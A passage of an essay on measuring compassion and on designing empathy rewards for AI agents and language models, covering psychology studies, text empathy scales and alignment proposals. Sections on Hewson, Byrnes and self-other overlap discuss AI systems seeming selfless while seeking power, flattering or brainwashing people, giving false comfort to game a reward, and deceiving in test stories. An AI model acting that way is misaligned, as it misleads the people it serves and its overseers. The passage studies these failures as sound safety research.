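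The best evidence that compassion differs from distress comes from experiments in which people hear an appeal for help and can easily leave. If leaving is difficult, distress can also lead people to help, because helping is a way to end their own discomfort. When leaving was easy, people who reported more compassion helped more, and people who reported more distress helped less. The two feelings often occur together, though. In the studies that Goetz and colleagues review, ratings of compassion and distress had correlations of 0.44 to 0.75.

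Training in empathy and training in compassion can also have different effects. In an experiment reported by Klimecki-Lenz (2014) in *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training*, one group practiced sharing other people's feelings and later practiced compassion, while a control group trained their memory. After the empathy training, videos of people suffering made the first group feel worse. After the compassion training, this increase in negative feeling reversed, positive feeling grew, and brain scans showed more activity in a separate network. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* lists the groups as 25 and 28 women and classifies the study as non-randomized. Because the compassion training always came second, some of the recovery may have come from getting used to such videos.

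The separation is probably less clean than this experiment suggests. According to Medical News Today, the neuroscientist Yoni Ashar found that when people listened to stories of hardship, compassion went with both happy and sad feelings. Ashar described it as a blend of warmth and distress. So someone who feels no discomfort about another's pain may be missing part of compassion, even if too much discomfort drives people away.

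### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom drew a moral conclusion from this kind of research in *Against Empathy* (2016). By empathy he means feeling what someone else feels. He compares it to a spotlight because it picks out one person and leaves out everyone else. People tend to empathize with those who are nearby, attractive or similar to themselves. Empathy also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people suffering, since nobody can feel the pain of a thousand people a thousand times as strongly.

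One of Bloom's examples is an experiment by Daniel Batson and coworkers about Sheri Summers, an invented ten-year-old with a fatal illness. She is waiting for treatment that would ease her pain. People who had tried to imagine her feelings were much more likely to move her up the waiting list, ahead of children with a stronger claim. Bloom recommends "rational compassion" instead, which means caring about people without sharing their feelings and then reasoning about how best to help.

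Much of this objection applies to compassion too. Goetz and colleagues cite evidence that people feel more compassion for those they are close to. They also cite an analysis of dozens of studies in which people got less sympathy the more control they had over the cause of their suffering (a correlation of −0.45). In another study, people felt pity for those with blindness or cancer, but anger towards those with obesity or a drug problem. A person could feel compassion for Sheri without sharing her pain and still move her up the list, so Bloom's proposal depends mostly on the reasoning.

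Defenders of empathy can also reply that people who never feel another's pain may not care enough to reason about it. Research gives this some support, finding that extremely violent people react very little to others' suffering. But this correlation doesn't show whether sharing pain is necessary or whether concern would be enough. It is also weak evidence about machines, which might come to help people through some other mechanism.

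Bloom's objection matters most when a system has to choose between people. If a system that allocates hospital beds is rewarded for responding to the most moving story, it will favor Sheri. An assistant talking to one grieving user isn't choosing between people, and understanding what the user feels will probably help it answer well.

### Five elements

*What is Compassion and How Can We Measure it?* (Strauss, Lever Taylor et al., 2016) compares definitions from psychology and Buddhism and combines them into five elements. The table lists one test for each element and a case that would pass the test without having the element.

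| Element | What someone could measure | Who could measure it | What would score well without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing suffering | Whether the helper detects distress that nobody mentions | A tester who knows which cases contain it | A system that treats every user as distressed |
| Seeing suffering as shared by all | Whether help stays the same when the sufferer changes | A tester who varies the sufferer's identity | A clerk who treats everybody alike because the rules say so |
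| Feeling moved | Reported feelings, heart rate, facial expression | The helper, or a laboratory | An actor, or a program that writes "my heart aches for you" |
| Bearing discomfort | Whether the helper stays with someone upsetting or hostile | An observer, or the sufferer | Someone who feels no discomfort |
| Acting to relieve it | Time or money given, and whether the sufferer is better off | An observer, or the sufferer some weeks later | A donor who wants his name on the hospital |

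Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. Suppose 10 out of 100 messages come from people in distress. A system that treats all 100 writers as distressed finds all 10 but is wrong about the other 90, so a tester can expose it by counting false alarms. The donor is harder to catch. A tester could see whether he still gives when he thinks nobody will know, but a system in training may learn to recognize such a test.

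Feeling moved is the hardest element of compassion to test in a machine. A person's report of sadness is evidence of sadness because people don't usually say they are sad unless they are. A language model has learned from many such reports and can produce them whether or not it feels anything. Rewarding it for expressing emotion would therefore train the expression, and we couldn't tell from the score whether the model felt the emotion.

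Strauss and colleagues count bearing discomfort as an element of compassion because people who feel overwhelmed tend to withdraw from the sufferer. A system that feels no discomfort has none to bear, so lacking this element might not make it less helpful. But it can still let people down as an overwhelmed person would. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small language model sometimes responded to emotional messages containing a medical question by referring the user to crisis services without answering the question.

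The list is open to dispute. Strauss and colleagues accept that some elements may help compassion to arise without being part of it. A man who is moved by a beggar's suffering and wants to help, but hurries off because he can't bear the sight, has felt compassion by Goetz and colleagues' definition, but at best an incomplete form of it by the five-element definition. The final element also combines wanting to help with helping. A prisoner who wants to help his sick mother but can't would get nothing from a reward based on results.

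### Asking people about themselves

Most measures of compassion are questionnaires that people fill in about themselves. Strauss and colleagues searched 2,146 papers, found nine questionnaires that met their criteria, and gave them quality scores between 2 and 7 out of 14. No questionnaire covered all five elements, and some items used the word "compassion" without defining it, so each person had to decide what it meant. Two scales intended to measure compassion for others had a correlation of only 0.27 when the items on one were about strangers. A designer who trained a system to score well on one would have little reason to expect a high score on the other.

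Members of the same group then built a better scale, described in *Development and Psychometric Properties of the Sussex-Oxford Compassion Scales (SOCS)* (Gu, Baer and colleagues, 2019). They interviewed 22 researchers and teachers of meditation from six continents, who suggested 155 statements about compassion for others. After removing duplicates and unsuitable statements, they gave the remaining 57 to health care staff in the south of England. For each element of compassion, they kept the four statements whose answers were most closely related to it. The final scale has 20 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all true") to 5 ("always true").

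The answers of both health care staff and students fitted the five-element structure. That shows that people who agree with one statement about noticing suffering tend to agree with the others, but not that they notice suffering. Health care staff also have a reason to exaggerate, because admitting to a lack of compassion could harm their careers. A language model can get a perfect score by choosing "always true" 20 times, so the scale would be almost worthless as a reward.

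### Bodies, costs and bystanders

Bodily signals are harder to fake. In one experiment that Goetz and colleagues describe, young children watched a film about a girl whose pet bird had died, another about a girl with a disability who struggled to walk, and a third about children frightened by a thunderstorm. Their heart rates fell during the first two films and rose during the third. Distress also makes people sweat more, so their skin conducts electricity better. These signals separate compassion from distress fairly well, although the storm itself may have frightened the children watching. They can't be measured in a language model, which has no body.

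People often fail to recognize compassion from a face. When American participants saw photographs of a face meant to show compassion, 30% chose "compassion" and 37% chose "sadness". In India, only 17% chose "compassion". A reward function that used facial expressions to detect compassion, as Hibbard hoped to detect happiness, would therefore often confuse it with sadness. Touch worked better than faces. People who felt a stranger's hand on their forearm correctly identified sympathy 57% of the time in the United States and 48% in Spain, compared with less than 8% expected from guessing.

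Conduct is better evidence of motive when it involves a sacrifice. In another study, children watched a video about a family in which the parents had died, and those who reported more compassion gave away more of the money they had earned by taking part. Giving up money suggests that a child cares about something besides money, though perhaps only about looking generous. It is less clear what a language model could sacrifice, since it has no savings and doesn't get tired. One option is to make helping lower its score on another task. If a model gives up 3 points to help a stranger, the sacrifice is informative only if the model's training doesn't reward helping with more than 3 points, because otherwise the model gains overall by helping.

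Observers and recipients can judge whether someone helped, but their ratings may reflect something other than compassion. In two of the nine questionnaires, hospital patients rate the people who cared for them. One includes items on timely treatment and skill with equipment, and the other includes an item on prompt test results. Strauss and colleagues observe that competence isn't the same as compassion, and that the hospital, rather than the nurse, may be responsible for delays. Patients may reasonably care more about getting painkillers on time than about what the nurse feels. But a hospital that used the score as a target could raise it by hiring more staff, without anyone becoming more compassionate.

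Strauss and colleagues also quote a warning about measuring "what is easy to quantify, rather than what is important". The easiest thing to quantify in a conversation with a language model is the text of its reply.

### Scoring empathy in writing

The best-known scale for empathy in text is EPITOME, which Ashish Sharma and coworkers published in 2020 in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. They developed it for online forums where people in distress get replies from other users. Trained raters score each reply on three aspects of empathy, each as 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong).

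- Emotional reactions: does the writer express a feeling, such as concern, in response to the post? "Everything will be fine" is weak, and "I'm so sad this happened to you" is strong.
- Interpretations: does the writer show an understanding of what the person feels? "I know how you feel" is weak, and "you must be dreading that conversation" is strong.
- Explorations: does the writer ask about feelings that the post doesn't mention? "What happened?" is weak, and "are you afraid they'll be ashamed of you?" is strong.

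Sharma and coworkers collected ratings for about 10,000 pairs of posts and replies and trained a language model to predict the ratings. The scale is more precise than a general question about empathy, because raters have to identify the words that justify each score. But it measures what a reply communicates, so it covers noticing suffering and expressing feeling much better than it covers relief.

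Suppose a woman writes that she has lost her job and can't face telling her parents. A reply made up of the three strong examples above would get 2 on every part but wouldn't help her with either problem. A reply that told her she had been dismissed unlawfully and had two weeks left to appeal would get 0 on every part. The best reply would probably do some of both, but a reward based on EPITOME alone would be no higher for mentioning the appeal.

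Trained raters are expensive, so developers want automatic ones. Shi and colleagues, who mainly studied whether warmth makes models less accurate, also tested how well several automatic raters agree with people. They used "everyday" questions, which were open-ended, and "verifiable" questions, which had a correct answer. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic and an unempathetic answer with similar facts and length, and a smaller model wrote a short neutral one. Three to five people rated each answer's empathy from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the median. Each automatic rater then had to pick the more empathetic answer in each pair.

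| Automatic rater | Everyday questions | Verifiable questions | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 85% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 85% | 78% |
| Shi and colleagues' small classifier | 70% | 88% | 76% |
| Earlier warmth score | 25% | 44% | 31% |

Leaving aside any ties, people chose the answer with the lower warmth score about 69% of the time. Shi and colleagues criticize existing raters of this kind for relying on superficial signs of warmth and for length bias. Whatever the cause, researchers who use such a score to show that a model has become more empathetic may be measuring something that people don't recognize as empathy.

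Agreement of 80% is respectable, given that people disagree among themselves. Shi and colleagues found that raters used the 1-to-5 scale very differently but tended to agree on which of two answers to the same question was more empathetic. This favors using comparisons, as the Bradley–Terry method does, over absolute scores. Both commercial models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Still, these figures come from a fixed set of answers. Some pairs compared an empathetic answer with a subtly different unempathetic one, and others compared it with the short neutral answer. Shi and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Gemini detect large differences in empathy but are less reliable on subtle ones. Once a model has learned the obvious things, most of the remaining differences are subtle, so training would increasingly depend on comparisons that the rater judges less reliably. The people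 in this test also judged answers to someone else's question, and the person who needs comfort may want something different.

### What people rate and what they choose

C. Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger, psychologists at Penn State, studied that difference by letting people choose whether a human or an AI would respond to them. They report in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that people rated AI-written responses as more empathetic than human ones and felt more heard by them, but usually preferred to get empathy from a human. The researchers call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". Even trained crisis responders mostly got lower ratings than the AI, and frequent AI users were no more likely to choose it.

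One possible explanation is effort. The psychologist Anat Perry has argued that human empathy matters because the person offering it gives something up, so a friend who spends an evening listening shows that you are worth that time. An AI system can comfort a million people without giving up anything. However, people rated the AI as having put more effort into its responses than the humans had, which complicates this explanation. Wenger notes that they may have answered as if the AI were a person. Apparent effort also raised the empathy ratings of human responses more than those of AI responses.

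A reward based on ratings of the text would favor whatever the AI already does well. A reward based on people's choices couldn't easily fix what they dislike, because they object to the sender being an AI, which rewording can't change. It might even reward the system for hiding that it is an AI. Neither measure shows whether the person felt better the next day.

The paradox also depends on having a choice. Cameron and Wenger let people choose between a human and an AI, but someone awake at three in the morning may have only the AI. A preference for humans when both are available doesn't show that the AI's response is worthless to someone with no alternative.

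### Whose suffering counts

Most definitions of compassion don't limit who can receive it, but measures usually do. One questionnaire has separate versions for loved ones and for strangers, because people devoted to their families may care little about anyone else. Compassion for others doesn't imply compassion for oneself, either. Strauss and colleagues cite a study that found no correlation between the two among undergraduates and only a weak one (0.28) among people who meditate, although Buddhist writers often treat self-compassion as a precondition for compassion towards others.

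Some meditation practices start with concern for people close to the meditator and extend it to enemies and eventually to every being that can feel. Strauss and colleagues' second element of compassion, understanding that suffering is universal in human experience, is narrower because it leaves out other animals. Someone could have that understanding and help every person in need while keeping hens in cages too small to turn around in.

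A tester could check for this by describing the same injury to a child, a stranger, a dog and a fish, and comparing the responses. A fish may suffer less than a child from the same injury, and weaker concern would then be appropriate. Whoever scores the responses therefore has to decide how much each creature can suffer, and that judgment becomes part of the reward. Scoring is harder when the subject is an AI system, because nobody knows whether AI systems can suffer at all. Researchers have begun to test how AI systems treat one another, but if compassion is a response to suffering, consideration for a system that can't suffer isn't compassion.

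Concern for those who suffer seems to exist in every culture that psychologists have studied. Young children in Malaysia, Indonesia, Israel and Germany all showed sympathy for a woman whose balloon had burst. Cultures differ more in whom people help. Goetz and colleagues cite research in which people in China and Japan helped members of their own groups more than Americans did, while Americans helped outsiders more. A rubric that gives full marks only for treating relatives and strangers alike would build one side of that cultural difference into the reward.

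Cultures also differ in how much motives matter. Graves and Compson (2024), in *Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being*, write that Western moral traditions often focus on a person's intentions, while many others focus more on outcomes. People raised in these other traditions might be less troubled by the man who comforts his dying neighbor in the hope of an inheritance. Graves and Compson also cite a study in which some elderly patients in Japan preferred a robot's care because they didn't feel obliged to return it. The effort that Perry considers essential to human empathy gave these patients a reason to avoid human care.

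## What happens when another's welfare is made the agent's own reward?

Instead of scoring an agent for signs of compassion, a designer can make its reward depend on how another being fares. The simplest other-regarding reward of this kind is

R = r + wW

where r is what the agent earns for itself, W is the other's welfare and w is a weight. If w is 0, the agent is indifferent to the other person. If w is 1, it will give up a point of its own whenever that raises the other's welfare by more than a point. A negative weight amounts to spite. When an action affects several people, the designer adds a weighted term for each of them. Hibbard's machine, whose reward was human happiness, had a W and no r.

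The hard part is that nobody can measure another's welfare directly, so the reward has to use an estimate, which is a proxy like any other.

### When looking away scores best

Suppose an agent meets a man with chest pain, whose welfare is −10. The agent can get him treatment, which carries a penalty of 4 for the agent and raises his welfare to −2. It can tell him that he only has indigestion, which carries a penalty of 1. He then looks relieved, so his welfare appears to be −3, but the delay in treatment lowers it to −12. Or the agent can look away, which carries no penalty and leaves it with no distress to observe, so it estimates his welfare at 0. The totals below use a weight of 1.

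| Action | Cost | Apparent welfare | True welfare | Total on apparent welfare | Total on true welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 4 | −2 | −2 | −6 | −6 |
| False comfort | 1 | −3 | −12 | −4 | −13 |
| Look away | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |

If the reward uses the other's true welfare, helping earns the most when w, the weight on that welfare, is above 0.5. Its reward of −4 − 2w is then greater than the −10w for looking away. If the reward uses apparent welfare instead, looking away earns the most and helping the least.

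Raising the weight gives the agent more reason to look away, though a designer who saw it ignoring people might conclude that it didn't care enough and try this. With apparent welfare, a weight above 3 does make helping score higher than false comfort. But looking away still scores 0, and the totals for helping and false comfort fall as the weight rises. At a weight of 10, helping scores −24.

### Imagining oneself in the other's place

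An agent also needs some idea of what is good or bad for the other. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had the agent use itself as a guide. Q-learning is a method in which an agent estimates the future reward that each action will bring, and "deep" means that a neural network makes the estimates. Their agent learns these selfish estimates in the usual way. It then imagines swapping places with the other, uses the same estimates to value the other's position, and averages the two:

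empathic value = β × (value of own position) + (1 − β) × (value of the other's position)

The weight on the agent's own value is β, called selfishness, and the weight on the other's value is 1 − β. When β is 1, this is ordinary Q-learning. Suppose a robot can barge into a cat, after which its own position is worth 100 and the cat's is worth 0, or go around, after which both are worth 90. Barging scores 100β and going around scores 90, so the robot barges only if β is above 0.9.

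The first experiment put a robot in a grid world with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned 1 point for every step it stayed in operation, up to 500 steps. When the two collided, the one above or to the right harmed the other. A harmed robot stopped working, and a harmed cat left the grid. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They also learned more slowly and survived for less time on average, because the cat was the only danger and a robot that got rid of it was safe. With enough training, though, they learned to survive without harming the cat.

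In the second experiment, a robot shared nine batteries with a simulated human, who also moved at random. For each of them, the first battery collected was worth 1 point, the second 0.9, and so on. A robot that takes all nine gets 5.4 points and leaves the human with none. If it takes five and the human takes four, they get 4 and 3.4 points, for a total of 7.4. The researchers measured equality as twice the smaller share divided by the total, which gives 0 in the first case and about 0.92 in the second. Robots with a selfishness of 0.5 produced the most equal results. At 1 they hoarded batteries, and at 0.25 they ended up with fewer than the human.

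These results show that the method can work in tiny worlds where swapping places makes sense. The researchers wrote the swap by hand, and the robot could imagine the cat's position even when the cat was out of sight. More importantly, the robot spared the cat only because it had learned that collisions were bad for robots. A robot armored well enough to survive any collision would place no value on avoiding one, either for itself or for the cat.

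Bussmann and colleagues recognize that others may want different things from the agent, as a robot might benefit from being plugged into a wall socket but a cat would not. They suggest combining their method with ways of learning what others want, which would replace the golden rule with "do unto others as they would have you do unto them". They also mention a more cautious version in which the agent projects only its negative rewards, since physical harm is bad for most creatures while tastes in food vary. If the agent has to consider several others, the designer could average their values or use the lowest, which would give priority to whoever is worst off.

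### Kindness as a motive for language models

Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, proposes something similar for language models. He worries that developers reward models for replies that people approve of while also giving the models motives of their own, such as curiosity or a drive to gain influence over their surroundings. A model might then learn to appear selfless while pursuing power. To counter this, he proposes adding kindness as a motive, which he defines as maximizing another individual's reward.

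The model has no access to the other person's reward function, so Hewson assumes it is the same as the model's. In his algorithm, the model replies to a user and then writes the user's next message itself. The algorithm swaps the names, so that the user's message appears to be the model's, and scores it with the model's own reward function. The training reward is that score plus a term for the model's other motives.

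Hewson reports no experiment, and the algorithm has an obvious problem. Developers design a language model's reward to rate an assistant's replies, so a simulated user who wrote like a good assistant would score highly. A bereaved woman who answers "ok. thanks" might have got what she needed, but her message would probably score badly. The model also writes the simulated user's messages that determine its reward, so training could teach it to imagine more eloquent users instead of treating real ones better.

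Hewson acknowledges that people want different things from the model and that the method lacks a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and want. He also notes that the method accounts only for the person in the conversation. If that person asks for help bullying a classmate, the kindness reward doesn't include the classmate's welfare.

### More options, or more equal shares

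A designer can avoid guessing what someone wants by rewarding the agent for giving that person more choices. According to Hewson, *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) takes this approach, defining altruism as maximizing the number of states another agent could reach. For example, the agent can help someone by opening a locked door without knowing whether they want to go to the kitchen or the garden.

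Rewarding an agent for giving a person more options respects that person's wishes better than most estimates of welfare do, because the person still chooses. But a count of options treats them all alike, so the agent would be rewarded for unlocking the medicine cabinet for a toddler and penalized for hiding a friend's cigarettes at his own request. The count also misses suffering that leaves someone's options unchanged, as when a man is crying at home but is free to go anywhere he likes.

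*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adds a bonus for empathy to the task reward and subtracts a penalty for side effects. To help it judge side effects, the agent learns what its situation would be worth under randomly generated reward functions as well as its real one.

A designer can also reward fairness. Hughes and colleagues (2018) gave learning agents an aversion to inequality, which economists had earlier proposed to explain human behavior. For two agents, the reward is

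R = r − a × (how much less the agent has) − b × (how much more the agent has)

Suppose an agent has 8 points and another has 2. Keeping the 8 scores 8 − 6b, while sharing equally scores 5, so the agent shares if b is above 0.5. But the formula rewards equality no matter how the agent achieves it. If b is above 1, an agent that can't share would destroy 6 of its own points, because having 2 each scores 2 and keeping the 8 scores less. If the agent has the 2 points instead, any positive value of a gives it a reason to destroy the other's surplus. Compassion gives no reason to do either, because nobody ends up better off.

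For comparison, Bussmann and colleagues used a cruder version in their battery experiment, multiplying an ordinary robot's reward by the current level of equality. They had to write this rule for the task, as they did the 100-point penalty for harming the cat in the other experiment. The empathic robot needed neither, which is its main attraction for designers who can't list every possible harm in advance.

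### Sympathy as a reward in the brain

Humans may already have a reward that depends on other people's welfare. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, regards the brain as a reinforcement learner whose innate drives act as its reward function, so that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes one part of this function, "Sympathy Reward", which makes people feel good when a friend or someone they admire seems happy, and bad when that person seems to be suffering. Byrnes hypothesizes that this reward comes from a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but says in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that the hypothesis needs much more work, especially experimental data.

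The obvious benefit is that people want their friends to suffer less and feel relieved when they ease that suffering. Byrnes thinks the same reward also influences moral reasoning, and that people find the principle that nobody should suffer appealing largely because the thought of suffering feels bad.

He lists five ways in which Sympathy Reward can fail to respond to real suffering. Suppose a factory owner's workers are exhausted.

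1. She may not think about them at all.
2. She may think about them without seeing them as people, for instance as parts of a machine.
3. She may regard them as enemies, in which case their suffering feels good.
4. She may regard them as unimportant, which weakens her sympathy without removing it.
5. She may believe that they are fine.

These failures can be innocent mistakes, but Byrnes argues that the reward also encourages them. The factory owner feels bad when her workers are exhausted. She can stop feeling bad by shortening their hours, but she can also look away, either by staying out of the factory or by persuading herself that the workers are lazy or enjoy the work. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that anxiety holds their attention, that love and a general interest in other people play a part, and that people like to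 think of themselves as compassionate.

Looking away may also work less well for people than for the agent in the table. *Reward Function Design* (2025), also by Byrnes, uses a spider as an example. If a reward function penalizes only the sight of a spider, someone can escape the penalty by closing their eyes. People who close their eyes still feel afraid because, in his account, the brain's reward responds to the belief that a spider is nearby. Sympathy works the same way, so people can feel bad about a friend who is suffering in another country.

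A reward based on the agent's beliefs would change the result for the man with chest pain. An agent that knew his condition would score −10 for looking away, −13 for false comfort and −6 for helping, so it would help. Most reward functions in AI instead depend on outward behavior or the state of the world. To base them on beliefs, developers would have to read the beliefs from inside the system. Such a reward would also give the agent a reason to avoid learning that the man is ill, for example by never asking how he feels.

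A different problem remains even if the agent knows exactly how everyone feels. Suppose a widow wants to grieve for her husband without medication. Her mood is −6, and a drug slipped into her tea would raise it to 2. If W measures mood, the reward for drugging her is 8w, and her refusal doesn't appear in the formula. *Social drives 1* gives similar examples, including lobotomies and machines that supply pleasant experiences to people who don't want them. Byrnes thinks sympathy does push people towards such things, although other motives usually outweigh it. Hewson hopes to avoid the problem by maximizing the person's whole reward function, which he expects to include a desire for autonomy. That would help if the model knew the widow's reward function, but his algorithm uses the model's own instead.

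Sympathy also lets people manipulate one another, since someone who looks miserable gets help. And it can lead a person to help whoever is in front of them at the expense of others, which Byrnes considers the main thing Bloom gets right in his case against empathy.

### Approval as a counterweight

Byrnes thinks "Approval Reward" is what usually stops people from drugging the widow. It resembles Sympathy Reward, except that the other person's feelings are about oneself. People enjoy being liked and admired by those they look up to, and they dislike being blamed. They also get some of this reward just from imagining how they look to others. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues that this develops into pride in being a certain kind of person, such as one who is honest and respects other people's choices. Someone who takes pride in that wouldn't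 drug a widow even if nobody would ever know.

The same post considers putting both rewards into a future AI that learns as the brain does. With Sympathy Reward alone, Byrnes expects a very capable AI to maximize pleasure ruthlessly, for example by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward would push against this, but it creates other problems. In the chest pain example, suppose onlookers approve of anyone who seems to be helping, and their approval adds 7 points to a reward based on apparent welfare. Helping now then scores 1 in total, false comfort 3 and looking away 0, so the agent gives false comfort instead of looking away. If the onlookers could recognize false comfort and their disapproval subtracted 7 points instead of adding 7, false comfort would score −11 and the agent would help.

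Byrnes has a similar concern. He expects an AI to learn to seem honest more easily than it learns to be honest, because people react to how it comes across. An AI that seeks immediate approval would flatter people, and one that seeks their eventual approval might brainwash them. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argues that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because the reward function can respond only to the lies it detects.

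He also worries that approval keeps people decent only while others have the power to catch and shame them. If so, it would not protect against an AI far more powerful than everyone around it. After arguing both sides, he concludes that some motives of pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the designer sets them up in the right way. An honest person may feel bad about a lie that would please everyone, and may happily annoy people by disagreeing with them, which suggests that fear of getting caught isn't the only thing that keeps people decent.

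Byrnes also worries that sympathy might override social norms in the long run. An AI that followed the norms but aimed to maximize pleasure could gradually change them until they allowed it to do so. He responds that an extremely strong Sympathy Reward would overwhelm every other motive and an extremely weak one would do nothing, so some strength in between should have a useful effect without taking over. He admits that nobody knows what that strength is.

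There may be no such strength. In the chest pain example, on true welfare, the agent helps if w is above 0.5. Suppose that drugging the widow brings the agent 20 points of disapproval and no other penalty. It drugs her if 8w is more than 20, so any weight between 0.5 and 2.5 gives the right result in both cases. Now suppose the agent invents a drug that raises her mood by 100 points. It will use it at any weight above 0.2, so no weight gives the right result in both cases. People have never had such a drug, so the balance between sympathy and approval in humans doesn't show that the balance would hold in an AI that could make one. Designers might restore the range if they thought to add a penalty that grew with the size of the intervention.

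The designer must also decide who deserves sympathy. People can feel sympathy for teddy bears while withholding it from other people. Byrnes leans towards an AI tuned specifically to care about people, with animals doing well to the extent that people want them to. He thinks people mostly want animals to do well when it requires no sacrifice. Such an AI would do little for hens in small cages, since better cages cost money.

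His current favorite plan, which relies less on anyone's approval, is an AI that strongly dislikes confusion and comes to take pride in working out the truth and telling people, even when they don't want to hear it. He says "I hate it and expect it to fail", but prefers it because the alternatives seem worse. In a comment on *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, he says he has "strong concerns" that Approval Reward won't work on such an AI, though no proof that it can't. All of this concerns a type of AI that nobody has built yet. Today's language models may pick up human attitudes to drugging widows in pretraining, without a reward for sympathy or approval.

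### Whether empathy comes free

If Byrnes is right, designers who want sympathy in such an AI have to build it in. Others, including Beren Millidge (2023), think sympathy arises from the way brains learn. Byrnes (2024) quotes Millidge's argument at length in *Against empathy-by-default* before replying to it.

Millidge notes that the brain has a detailed picture of the world but gets only simple reward signals. It can't try every situation, so it learns to predict reward from a situation's features. (Millidge calls this predictor a "reward model", but it is part of the agent, unlike the reward models that developers train on human comparisons.) "I am eating" and "Ahmed is eating" share many features, so a predictor that has learned to expect reward from the first may also expect some from the second. A brain with a purely selfish reward could therefore come to value Ahmed's meal. Millidge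 thinks evolution then extended this basic empathy in some cases and restricted it in others, for example towards rivals.

*Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* argues that humans built their models of themselves from circuits that had evolved to model other apes. On this view, the two models still share machinery for emotions, so people feel empathy by default for anything they see as similar to themselves.

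Byrnes replies with an analogy to tofu and feta. They look alike and people eat both with a fork, but nobody keeps liking feta just because they like tofu, since one bite teaches them the difference. Similarly, a brain that expects pleasure from Ahmed's meal soon learns that it tastes nothing when Ahmed eats. Suppose it expects 10 points of reward from its own meals and, because of the resemblance, 4 from Ahmed's. Each time Ahmed eats, the actual reward is 0, and the brain corrects half of the error. Its expectation falls to 2, then 1, then 0.5, and after five of Ahmed's meals it is about 0.1.

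Byrnes accepts that a baby might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get a hug. He also accepts that thinking about Ahmed's happiness uses some of the same neurons as being happy, and that evolution may have built sympathy on this overlap. But the overlap doesn't motivate anyone by itself. If something in the brain stops it from correcting the error, he wants to know exactly what that is.

A reader of the post objected that the correction might never come, because being nice to people usually brings rewards. If Ahmed shares his food when he is in a good mood, his happiness predicts one's own reward. Byrnes answered that people readily drop childhood habits once the incentives change, and that teenagers are notorious for neglecting their parents' feelings even while depending on them. The objection also explains something weaker than compassion, since a man who values Ahmed's happiness only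 for the free meals is in the same position as the one who comforts his dying neighbor for the inheritance.

Byrnes seems to have the stronger argument for an agent that keeps learning and regularly sees others eat. The case is less clear for a system that stops learning at release, because any spillover that survived training would persist. Developers would still have to check for it, since training might have removed it in exactly the situations where it mattered.

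### Training a model to treat "self" and "other" alike

Developers could also create the overlap deliberately. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, took the idea from research showing that extreme altruists' brain activity for their own pain and for someone else's is more similar than other people's. Byrnes names Carauleanu as someone who has made claims like Millidge's, but the training method avoids Byrnes's main objection because it directly makes the representations of self and other more similar, rather than relying on the resemblance to survive by itself.

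The researchers, from the company AE Studio, tested language models on a story in which the model and a burglar named Bob both want to steal an expensive object. Only the model knows which room it is in, and Bob asks. Sending him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. For training, they wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one was about the model ("suggest one room to yourself") and the other was about Bob. They ran both through the model and compared its internal activity at one layer. Training then reduced the average squared difference between the two. Nobody scored the model's answers during training, so this isn't a reward in the usual sense.

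The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers. The last two columns are for new stories, about a treasure hunt and an escape room. Before training, all three models deceived Bob at least 98% of the time in these stories.

| Model | Before training | When asked to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, after | Escape room, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
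| Gemma, 27 billion | 100 | 100 | 9.4 | 0 | 6.6 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100 | 100 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.5 |

The training had a large effect, while asking the models to be honest had almost none. In the treasure hunt, the training barely affected the smallest model, which suggests that this model had learned something specific to burglars and rooms. The two larger models did much better on the new stories but scored slightly lower on a general test of ability. They could also still distinguish Bob's knowledge from their own, and when Bob had seen an object in a different place, they nearly always reported correctly where he thought it was.

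Carauleanu and colleagues note that these scenarios are simple and that they have yet to test models that hide their intentions over long periods. The models they did test are several generations old, and the stories are all of one type. A model asked to suggest a room to itself would name the one with the valuable object, so a model that treats Bob as itself gives him the honest answer. In other situations, treating someone as oneself leads to assuming that they want the same things, a mistake Hewson and Bussmann had to worry about. It is also unclear whether compassion would favor the honest answer in Bob's case, since the owner of the house would presumably prefer him to leave with the cheap object.

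The researchers also tried the method on a simulated agent that knew which of two landmarks was the goal. A second agent didn't know and followed the first. The first agent earned a reward for luring the second to the wrong landmark, and learned to do so. When the researchers added overlap training but left that reward in place, the first agent's behavior became close to that of an agent that had never had a reason to deceive.

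This result is weaker evidence that overlap can resist a bad incentive than it appears, because the agent may have learned to ignore the other agent. Training pushed its internal activity when the other agent was in view ("other") to match its activity when the other agent was out of sight ("self"). That teaches it to behave as if nobody were there, except that another term in the training kept its movements close to what they had been. Ignoring others would stop an agent from luring them into a trap, but it would also stop the agent from helping them out of one.

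## How is empathy turned into a reward for language models?

Researchers who want an empathetic language model usually reward what it writes rather than its internal activity. They have to choose what to score, such as the wording of a reply, the user's reaction to it, or how well the model seems to have understood the user.

### Kinder rewrites and kinder refusals

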